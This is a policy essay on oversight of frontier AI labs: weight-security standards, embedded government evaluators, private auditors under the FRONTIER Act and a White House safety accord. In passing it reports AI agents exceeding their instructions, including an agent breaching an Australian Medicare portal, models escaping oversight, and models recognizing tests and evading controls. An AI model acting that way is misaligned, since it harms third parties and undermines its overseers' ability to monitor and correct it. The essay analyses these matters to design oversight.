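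Inspectors should attempt theft as well as check paperwork. Mitch and colleagues suggest that teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, attack the labs' defenses. Government teams can use classified reports, which private testers can't see, to copy the methods of foreign intelligence services. They can also run longer tests. One CISA team spent about eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three. But these teams are short of people, and CISA's shrank in 2025. Without money for testers, a mandate would run into the same problem as in health care.

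A standard also needs a rule for which models it covers. Mitch and colleagues sketch a system based on the computing power used in training, with the strictest duties above 10²⁶ operations. This measure is simple, and officials can apply it before training starts, but a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. If methods keep improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, after two years a lab could match the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing power. The new model would fall into the middle tier, where labs need not defend against foreign states. The regulator should therefore be able to lower the threshold and to apply the strictest duties to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests.

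In the same sketch, a lab that fails an inspection first gets a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical one. If it misses the deadline, fines start at $100,000 and rise to $10 million or more for the worst violations, with perhaps $5 million for each further day. The total could not exceed a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. The regulator could also publish the violation or suspend training and releases until the lab fixes the problem. A suspension would probably worry a leading lab more than a fine, because competitors could catch up in the meantime.

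Penalties can't bring back stolen weights, so it makes sense to punish labs for failing tests and for hiding break-ins, and to be more lenient with a lab that reports a theft promptly. If every theft led to a huge fine, labs would have a reason to hide thefts.

### The European version

The European Union has already made most of these choices. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that house them. The law presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the top American threshold sketched above. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains in its safety and security chapter how a company can comply.

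A company that signs the code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, the company's own insiders, and any other attackers it should expect. That minimum is close to SL3. The code lists measures such as an inventory of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews, but a company may use equally effective alternatives. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

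Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the AI Act is mandatory, and a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe has the binding law that the United States lacks, but it leaves much of the decision about defending against foreign states to the companies. The Commission would also find it hard to back a tougher goal with practical help, because the member states are responsible for intelligence work and security clearances.

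### Whether only a state project can stop a top foreign service

The evidence supports Aschenbrenner's view that a private company probably can't keep out a top foreign intelligence service on its own. RAND expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say labs may also need that help to reach the highest security levels for protecting research ideas.

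This doesn't mean the state has to own the lab. State ownership has not kept the government's own secrets safe, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies. Whether ownership is needed depends on which defenses only a government can provide, and whether it can provide them to a private company.

A rich company could meet most of the SL5 draft's requirements if ordered to. It can build a shielded data center, disconnect it from the internet, cap outgoing data and hire excellent private testers. It can buy encryption devices from two suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the link. It may also persuade chipmakers to add security features if it asks several years ahead. Labs have not done all this because it is expensive and slows research. A binding standard addresses that by imposing the same burden on every competitor.

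A lab can't find out for itself what a foreign intelligence service is planning, so CSET recommends that American agencies share what they know about attacks, along with their experience of running secure facilities. Where the details would expose a source, agencies can still pass on the practical lesson. CSET also wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how companies could reach the highest security levels. It warns that even the option of protecting some models from state attackers could take years to develop, because outside users have constant access to those models.

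An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details that companies could obtain themselves, and too few judgments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving labs a single federal contact and giving some lab employees security clearances so that officials can speak freely with them.

Vetting also depends on the state. A company can call an applicant's references, but it can't check intelligence files for links to a foreign service. The government already runs these checks on employees of private contractors who handle classified information. Requiring full clearances at AI labs would exclude many of their best researchers, since holders must be US citizens. The agency that does the checks also has a backlog already.

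A narrower check could also cover foreign staff. The lab would submit names, and the government would answer only pass or fail. Chemical plants used to screen people against the terrorist watchlist in this way, and the program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Watchlists contain mistakes, so anyone who fails needs a way to challenge the result. Congress would probably have to pass a law before officials could run such checks for AI labs.

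Counterintelligence is the security work that most clearly belongs to the government. Only the government may tap a suspected spy's phone or make an arrest, and it can do so to protect a private company, just as the police protect banks that they don't own. Mitch and colleagues suggest making threats to AI labs a higher priority for American intelligence collection. Labs also depend on the government for some equipment, since only the government and its contractors can get the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified use.

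The state can therefore provide a lab with almost everything it can't buy. The experience of defense contractors shows that the legal arrangements work, but not that they would stop a top-priority operation. A state project would still have fewer sites to defend and less trouble with lawsuits, which would make security easier to achieve, but the SL5 draft doesn't depend on those advantages.

Relying on government help also creates a risk for labs, because agencies can withdraw it. If a lab can't meet the standard without cleared staff, an official can close the lab by withdrawing their clearances. American courts rarely question the substance of clearance decisions, following the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives labs reason to worry about this. The statute should require agencies to help every lab the standard covers,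 and should require written reasons and a quick independent appeal for any refusal.

### How a binding standard scores

The ratings below assume a US law that includes government tests of whether model weights can be stolen, the appeal just described, and full security clearances for staff who can access the weights.

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail today | No lab has shown that it can stop a top foreign service; the mark becomes a pass once every lab survives staged thefts |
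| Sight | Fail | Officials would learn about break-ins, but not about dangerous abilities |
| Stopping | Fail | The regulator could suspend a lab for weak security, but not because a model is dangerous |
| Racing | Fail | Labs would share the cost of security but could still cut safety testing to keep up |
| Legitimacy | Partial | Congress would vote and the regulator would give reasons, but the law has not yet survived a change of party |
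| Concentration | Partial | High fixed costs could push out small labs, though Congress can require shared facilities |
| Political misuse | Partial | Officials would gain power over staff, with an appeal as the safeguard |
| Talent and competition | Fail | Clearances would exclude foreign researchers, and isolation would slow everyone's work |
| Secrecy | Partial | Closed sites would hide more from the public, but legislators could still see inspection results |
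| Provocation | Fail, narrowly | China might see the NSA's help as a military takeover of the labs, and no American court could correct that |

The mark for talent depends heavily on the vetting rule. If Congress chose the pass-or-fail check with a right of appeal, foreign researchers could stay and the mark would rise to partial. But the government would know less about each person with access to the weights, and the risk from insiders would be somewhat higher.

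## Placing government evaluators inside the companies

The largest gap in a security standard is that officials learn little from it about what a lab's models can do. Government evaluators stationed inside the company could fill that gap, and they could learn of a dangerous ability before the lab releases anything.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI also runs tests, but those are voluntary and a lab can withdraw from them. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates the change in Washington's attitude to AI to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. A government evaluator inside the company could have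 followed those capabilities as they developed.

### The SAFE AI Act

The main proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, 2026, and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. The outline calls for safety frameworks (a lab's written plans for finding and handling dangers), incident reports and civil penalties. Jacobs's office describes it as a minimum standard that states can build on.

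Under the December draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before a lab used them internally and again before release. The rival MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts leave testing to private organizations. The draft also includes powers to halt models and limit the pace of development, and an evaluator's findings could trigger those powers.

Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Without such standards, an evaluator can only check whether a lab has kept its own promises. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* separates compliance, meaning that a lab follows its framework, from adequacy, meaning that the framework is good enough. Suppose a lab promises that experts will spend ten hours testing whether a model helps users make bioweapons. Checking compliance means confirming that the experts spent the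 ten hours, while checking adequacy means judging whether ten hours is long enough to find out. ARI would let private auditors help check compliance one day but would always leave judgments of adequacy to the government.

The standards will be hard to write. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* objects to simply funding CAISI, on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet and nobody can say when a tester has done enough to call a model safe. That is a good reason to begin with standards for conduct, such as how long a lab must test and what it must do after a bad result. The lack of tests is a weaker reason to keep government evaluators out, because private testers don't have them either, and people who work with unreleased models every day are well placed to develop them.

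The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a lab sets an agent to collect public statistics, and the agent breaks into a hospital's database to get them. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital must show that the lab was careless, which is difficult if nobody can explain the agent's behavior. Under the draft, the lab could not defend itself by arguing that no one told the agent to break in.

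The liability rule gives labs a reason to deal with dangers that the evaluators miss. But a lab pays only for harm that a victim can prove, so it owes nothing for a near miss. A lab might also defend itself by pointing out that government evaluators had passed the model. Congress should rule out that defense, because it would weaken the liability rule.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the measures would not begin until July 2028. The government needs some of that time to hire people and write standards. Evaluators could get access sooner, though, because a small team can learn a lot about a lab before any standards exist.

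### What an evaluator would need to see

A statute should list what evaluators may see, because a lab could satisfy a general right to "access" by giving them only a desk and a chatbot account. The table below gives a workable minimum, with limits that protect the lab and its customers.

| Access | What evaluators could learn | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every large model, released or not, including versions without safeguards | What the lab's best system can do | They use the lab's machines and take no copy of the weights |
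| Records of training runs and computing use | Whether the lab has a model it hasn't reported | They see dates and totals, not training methods |
| Logs of the lab's own AI agents | Whether agents break rules or evade controls | They need a court order to read customers' conversations |
| Release and incident meetings | Whether managers act on bad results | They stay out of commercial and legal meetings |
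| Private interviews with staff | What employees are reluctant to write down | The lab may not punish anyone for talking |

The limit on evaluators' access to user conversations matters most to the public, because hundreds of millions of people tell chatbots about their health, money and politics. An evaluator with unlimited access to the logs could search them for the government, which would make a safety measure a means of surveillance.

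Evaluators have to test models before companies use them internally. ARI points to evidence that models used only inside a company can reach dangerous capability thresholds first. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition also asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment, citing models that had escaped human oversight.

Internal use has no clear starting point, because engineers try out a model throughout its training. A practical rule would treat it as starting when anyone other than the model's testers first uses the model for real work, or when the model can first change the lab's own code. If the rule applied only after a formal launch, a lab could use a model for months while calling it an experiment.

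Evaluators have two jobs that take different skills. ARI would have technical teams test the models and a separate team examine how the lab behaves. Evaluators can learn from tests that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the lab has done nothing about it, and from records that the lab never ran the tests. Neither method is fully reliable, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and their reasoning is getting harder to monitor.

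Access also needs a firm legal basis. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of businesses, and an inspector normally needs either consent or a procedure that lets the business object to a neutral judge first. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Nuclear plants accept inspectors as a condition of their licenses, but an unlicensed AI lab could challenge surprise searches. A statute should therefore provide for a quick court order when a lab refuses access.

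### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By long-standing practice, it keeps at least two inspectors at every site with an operating reactor. They normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

Federal rules require the plant to give the residents a free office and let them go wherever regular employees can go, as soon as they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. The federal rules also forbid employees to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. On a typical day, a resident visits the control room, looks at newly reported faults and attends a planning meeting. Specialists from a regional office come for work that needs deeper knowledge, such as checking welds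 or cybersecurity.

Resident inspectors do not run the plant and cannot order the operators to shut it down. They send their findings to the regional office, and more senior officials decide on penalties or orders. The company therefore remains responsible for safe operation, and inspectors don't have to punish managers they must keep working with.

The system's best-known failure came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner layer of stainless steel to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion, but that its inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. The NRC had inspectors on the site, but they did not recognize the leak as a serious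 danger.

NRC headquarters had also made a mistake. Before the discovery, its staff wanted plants like Davis-Besse to shut down for inspections by the end of 2001, but they let this one run into February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that they did so in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Rotating resident inspectors would not have prevented the delay, since the officials who allowed it worked at headquarters.

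AI evaluators would have a harder job than reactor inspectors in one respect. Reactor inspectors compare a plant with a detailed license and decades of engineering knowledge, and the plant changes slowly, while a lab can change its best model several times a year. Two resident evaluators could attend meetings and read incident reports at a lab, but they could not also test its models for every major danger.

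### Resident examiners at banks

Large banks are a closer comparison, because they are complicated, change quickly and pay much better than the government. ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Those teams see internal reports, question managers and write confidential findings that the bank has to answer.

They also failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed, and delivered its report in 2009.

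The report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and were therefore less aggressive in finding problems or following up on them. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. Some interviewees spoke openly of regulatory capture, and one had seen it set in within three weeks of starting the job.

The interviews are evidence about an institution's culture from people who knew it well, but they don't measure it, and interviews after a disaster encourage people to find someone to blame. Beim had no comparison group of examiners working outside the banks, so the report can't show how much of the deference came from working inside them. The likely mechanism is that examiners depend on a bank's staff for nearly all their information, and staff are more helpful to people they like.

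Later evidence suggests that the problem outlasted the crisis. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published parts of her secret recordings, in which colleagues worried about how firmly to question the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

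A large team can also look in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The *New York Times* reported that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from another federal regulator worked inside the bank, none of them in that office. Similarly, evaluators at an AI lab might test the public chatbot while the most capable model does research in another department.

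### The choices in designing a team

The government could hire evaluators or borrow them from other employers. Borrowed evaluators, called secondees, bring current skills quickly and later return to their employers. An existing federal program allows such loans from universities and nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies. That restriction is sensible here because researchers on loan from a lab would be inspecting either the company they will return to or one of its competitors. Government employees should lead every team, with academic secondees brought in for specialized tests.

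People who have left the labs for good can make useful evaluators, because they know where problems tend to go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, after both had worked at frontier labs. Such recruits would have to sell any shares in the companies they inspect, as American conflict-of-interest law usually requires. That could cost them a lot of money, so the hiring agency may need to let them sell over a few months before they start.

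Ordinary federal pay stops at just under $200,000 a year, and experienced AI researchers can earn several times that. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. A bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the testing program in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department's laboratories have secure computers and experts on nuclear weapons. But CAISI already has agreements with the AI companies, so moving the work would cause delays.

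Even well-paid evaluators can be tempted by a job at the lab. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they have recently examined. A similar rule for AI should cover every evaluator with access to an unreleased model, and the government could pay part of their salary during the wait so that the rule doesn't deter recruits.

Some evaluators will need security clearances. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for evaluations to draw on the intelligence agencies, since classified information may change whether a model is judged safe to release. For example, a test of biological knowledge is more useful if the tester knows which steps hostile groups have failed to master. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the clearances and arrangements for sharing such information don't exist in usable form. A cleared central team could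 write the tests that depend on classified information while residents without clearances start work on everything else.

Seven years is too long for an evaluator to stay at one lab, and a few months is too short to learn how the lab works. Replacing the whole team at once is also a mistake. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that, through turnover on its JPMorgan team, the New York Fed had lost much of its knowledge of the office responsible for the bank's trading losses. Terms of about two years, with a quarter of the team leaving every six months, would keep some experience in place. Someone who has never worked at the lab should also review the team's conclusions.

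Evaluators should have broad access to a lab's work but little authority to give orders. If a single evaluator could stop a model, lobbying would concentrate on that person, and the lab might hide more. But access is useless if nobody acts on what evaluators find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. A lab should therefore have to answer a serious finding in writing within a few days, and if it doesn't, the finding should go to an official who can act.

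CAISI's vacant directorship and informal line to the White House suggest that the evaluators' chain of command needs protection too. A chief examiner with a fixed term would be harder to pressure. Serious findings should go simultaneously to the Commerce Secretary and the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees, so that no single official can suppress them.

### The staff it would take

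The American and British institutes are small for this job. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and outside estimates put CAISI's staff at a few dozen. The UK AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million (close to $90 million) in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The British institute is stronger, but it relies on voluntary access and does not keep resident teams at the labs.

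OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should evaluate every frontier model before release but have no power to block releases, and that a lab could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement binds labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. If six labs each produced four major models a year, and each model needed testing before internal use and again before release, evaluators would have to run 48 tests a year, about as many as CAISI had completed in total by May 2026.

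A rough staffing estimate can start from the five dangers ARI wants labs to address: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. Two testers for each danger, four examiners for records and meetings, a leader and a deputy make 16 people per lab, or 96 for six labs. Adding a fifth to cover training, leave and handovers brings that to about 115. A central office would need perhaps 40 people to build tests and 30 for security, law and review of findings, bringing the total to about 185.

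If each person cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the staff would cost $74 million. Adding $25 million for computing power brings the total to about $100 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have authorized the same annual amount for CAISI, according to AI Brief's *Bipartisan House draft lays out a broad federal AI rulebook* (2026).

The yearly cost depends mainly on the size of the resident teams. It falls to about $76 million with eight people per lab and rises to about $370 million with 110 per lab, as at JPMorgan. The federal government could afford either. Finding the people is harder, since even the middle estimate requires more people than the UK institute has on its technical team. Khan nevertheless thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there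 are only about five frontier labs.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Australia's government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

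A resident evaluator at OpenAI would probably not have prevented the breach. Agents act in seconds, and no human team can watch all of them. A good team might have noticed earlier that such agents tended to exceed their instructions, and asked for tighter limits, but only if it had tested them on realistic tasks with real obstacles.

A resident evaluator would more plausibly have helped in the three months that followed. If OpenAI's staff understood in June what had happened, a resident who attended incident meetings would have known within days. If the company's monitoring missed the breach, the resident would have missed it too, unless the evaluation team searched the agent logs itself. A right to read incident reports helps only in the first case, so access to the logs is worth pressing for.

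Even a well-informed resident evaluator would have told the American government rather than the Australian one. A statute should therefore require the US government to warn affected countries within a set time, such as 72 hours, unless the warning would help an attacker. This should be a legal duty because American officials might otherwise hesitate to embarrass a leading American company.

Requiring companies to report incidents can leave the same gap if they have no resident evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report another incident, involving the software service RubyGems, in May 2026, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The law's definition of an incident is uncertain, and each company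 first decides for itself whether an event meets it. A resident can at least ask about an event that the company has decided not to report.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would have added little here. Australia might have sued over an action that nobody at OpenAI intended, but the damages would have been small because the harm was minor. A fine for late notice would be a better incentive in near misses like this one.

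### How embedded evaluators score

These ratings assume that Congress enacts the SAFE AI Act's provisions for evaluators and standards, along with enough staff, the access limits in the table above, a chief examiner with a fixed term, and reports to both parties. They leave out the Act's powers to halt models and set the pace of development.

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail | Evaluators could report weak security but could not keep out a foreign intelligence service |
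| Sight | Pass, once staffed | Officials would know each lab's best model, and an inspector general could check how fast findings travel |
| Stopping | Fail | Evaluators could recommend a halt but not order one |
| Racing | Fail, narrowly | No lab could skip the required tests, but one that took extra time would still fall behind |
| Legitimacy | Partial | Congress would vote and the chief examiner would publish reasons, but the law has not survived a change of party |
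| Concentration | Pass | Every lab would stay independent, and taxpayers would cover most of the cost |
| Political misuse | Partial | Officials could learn a critical company's secrets, though courts could enforce the limits on access |
| Talent and competition | Partial | Evaluators could carry ideas between rivals, though the law can punish them for it |
| Secrecy | Pass | Legislators would see more than they do now, and the public would get redacted reports |
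| Provocation | Pass, narrowly | A civilian safety team gives Beijing little new to object to, unless intelligence officers join it |

The most valuable benefit of placing government evaluators inside a lab is that the government can see what the lab is doing, but this benefit is also the easiest to lose. A team of four with no access to agent logs would technically satisfy many statutes, yet it would learn little beyond what the lab chose to tell it.

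## Using private auditors and voluntary agreements instead

Embedded evaluators need government staff that the United States doesn't yet have. A lighter design has private auditors inspect the labs. The government can license these auditors and require labs to hire them, or it can merely encourage labs to hire them. Private firms can recruit faster than the civil service and pay more. But the labs are their customers, and an auditor that reports a lab's failures may lose that lab's business.

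### Ball's case for private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A lab could choose one of them or none. The chosen body would audit the lab once a year, and a lab that met its standards would be protected from certain lawsuits.

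Those lawsuits fall under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. If a criminal used a certified lab's chatbot to run a fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the lab. The protection covers only misuse by other people, so if a lab's model escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers, the victims could still sue the lab. A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent lab would also lose its protection.

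Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody expects a phone company to compensate the victims of a fraudster who used its lines. Without a liability shield, Ball argues, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, one case at a time. He also expects competing bodies to adapt faster than a single regulator and to try new methods, such as automated monitoring by AI agents.

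Labs might all choose the most lenient body, so Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a lax body let one lab cause serious harm, the commission could revoke the body's license, and every lab it had certified would lose its protection. This would give careful labs a reason to avoid a body that accepts careless labs.

This works only if officials are willing to revoke a certifier's license. There are so few frontier labs that one body might certify most of them, and revoking its license would immediately expose those labs to lawsuits. Accounting had a similar problem after the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four big firms. When US prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005 rather than indict it. Many observers thought they did so partly for fear of being left with three.

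A lab that expects to fail an audit can also stay out and risk lawsuits instead. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the liability shield to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in damage. That would preserve some deterrence for the worst cases but make opting in less attractive.

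### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make private auditing compulsory for the largest labs. The bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, sorts developers into three tiers. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers.

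| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the past 36 months | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
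| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the past 36 months | Also retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

The top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a company raises $20 billion from investors, trains a powerful model for its own research and sells nothing. It would stay in the bottom tier, which requires neither an auditor nor a safety framework. Because it released nothing, it would have to report on its accidents but not on its models. Congress could close this gap by moving developers into a higher tier based on high spending alone.

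The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, therefore couldn't lower the computing threshold as training methods improve.

### How the audits would work

The yearly audit checks whether a lab has followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records, although the lab may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

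An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It would work as follows.

1. A firm applies for a license with a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The lab chooses a licensed IVO and pays it.
3. The lab gives the IVO the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, for models in internal use as well as released ones. The IVO must disclose any material limits on its access.
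4. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the lab and the Under Secretary simultaneously.
5. The lab has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary gets both answers within 30 days of the original report.
6. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report that within seven days.
7. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

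The bill treats a lab's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is more permissive than it sounds. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and carries a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the precautions easily meet the standard. The lab would probably also supply most of the evidence about the benefits.

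King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This approach is easier to update, but two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight would begin too late unless labs keep records as events happen. Otherwise, an IVO that asks months later why managers released a model may have to rely on the managers' memories.

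The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing labs don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license. The wait could easily reach 18 months, and would be longer if no suitable firm applied.

### What a fine of $1 million a day would do

A very large developer that breaks the IVO rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. A lab that earns $5 billion a year takes in about $13.7 million a day, so the maximum daily fine for one violation is about 7 percent of that.

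A fine of up to $1 million a day would hurt, but a lab would weigh it against what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose withholding records from the IVO lets a lab launch a model 30 days earlier, and the model brings in an extra $3 million of profit a day. The lab gains $90 million and pays at most $30 million in fines. The deterrent also weakens as a lab grows, because $1 million a day is only 0.7 percent of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion a year. A maximum fine based on revenue, like the European Union's, would grow with the lab. For a rich lab, the more serious threat is an injunction (a court order to comply), which the Attorney General could seek under the bill.

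The bill would fine a lab that refused access, missed a deadline or misled the government. It sets no fine for a lab that answers its IVO on time and openly declines to fix the problem, although the Under Secretary could write rules that require a fix.

The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to IVOs, whereas Ball offered it to labs. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO that assessed it only for death or serious injury, and only if they can prove willful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since few firms would audit models if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But under these rules, the main penalty for careless work is losing a license.

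### What the November revision changed

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on November 19, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still relies on IVOs but, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws. In July, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* had criticized that override and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

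### The White House accord

Until Congress acts, private auditing in the United States depends mainly on companies' promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The six signatories committed to technical controls on their models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

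On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

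The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the companies and agreed on these.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

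The controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Medicare portal breach fits that description fairly well.

Nothing yet enforces these commitments. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The dated commitments don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see or who receives the findings, and each lab writes its own minimum standards. A lab could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly consultancy.

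The promises still have some force. If a lab announced an audit and never commissioned one, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse it of deceiving the public. The law would allow any of the six companies to leave, but none will want to be the first to abandon an accord with the president. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, it will have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors.

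### An experiment with pollution auditors

Under both the accord and the July bill, a lab picks and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on that arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran there with the state regulator.

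The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the cost of honest work. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

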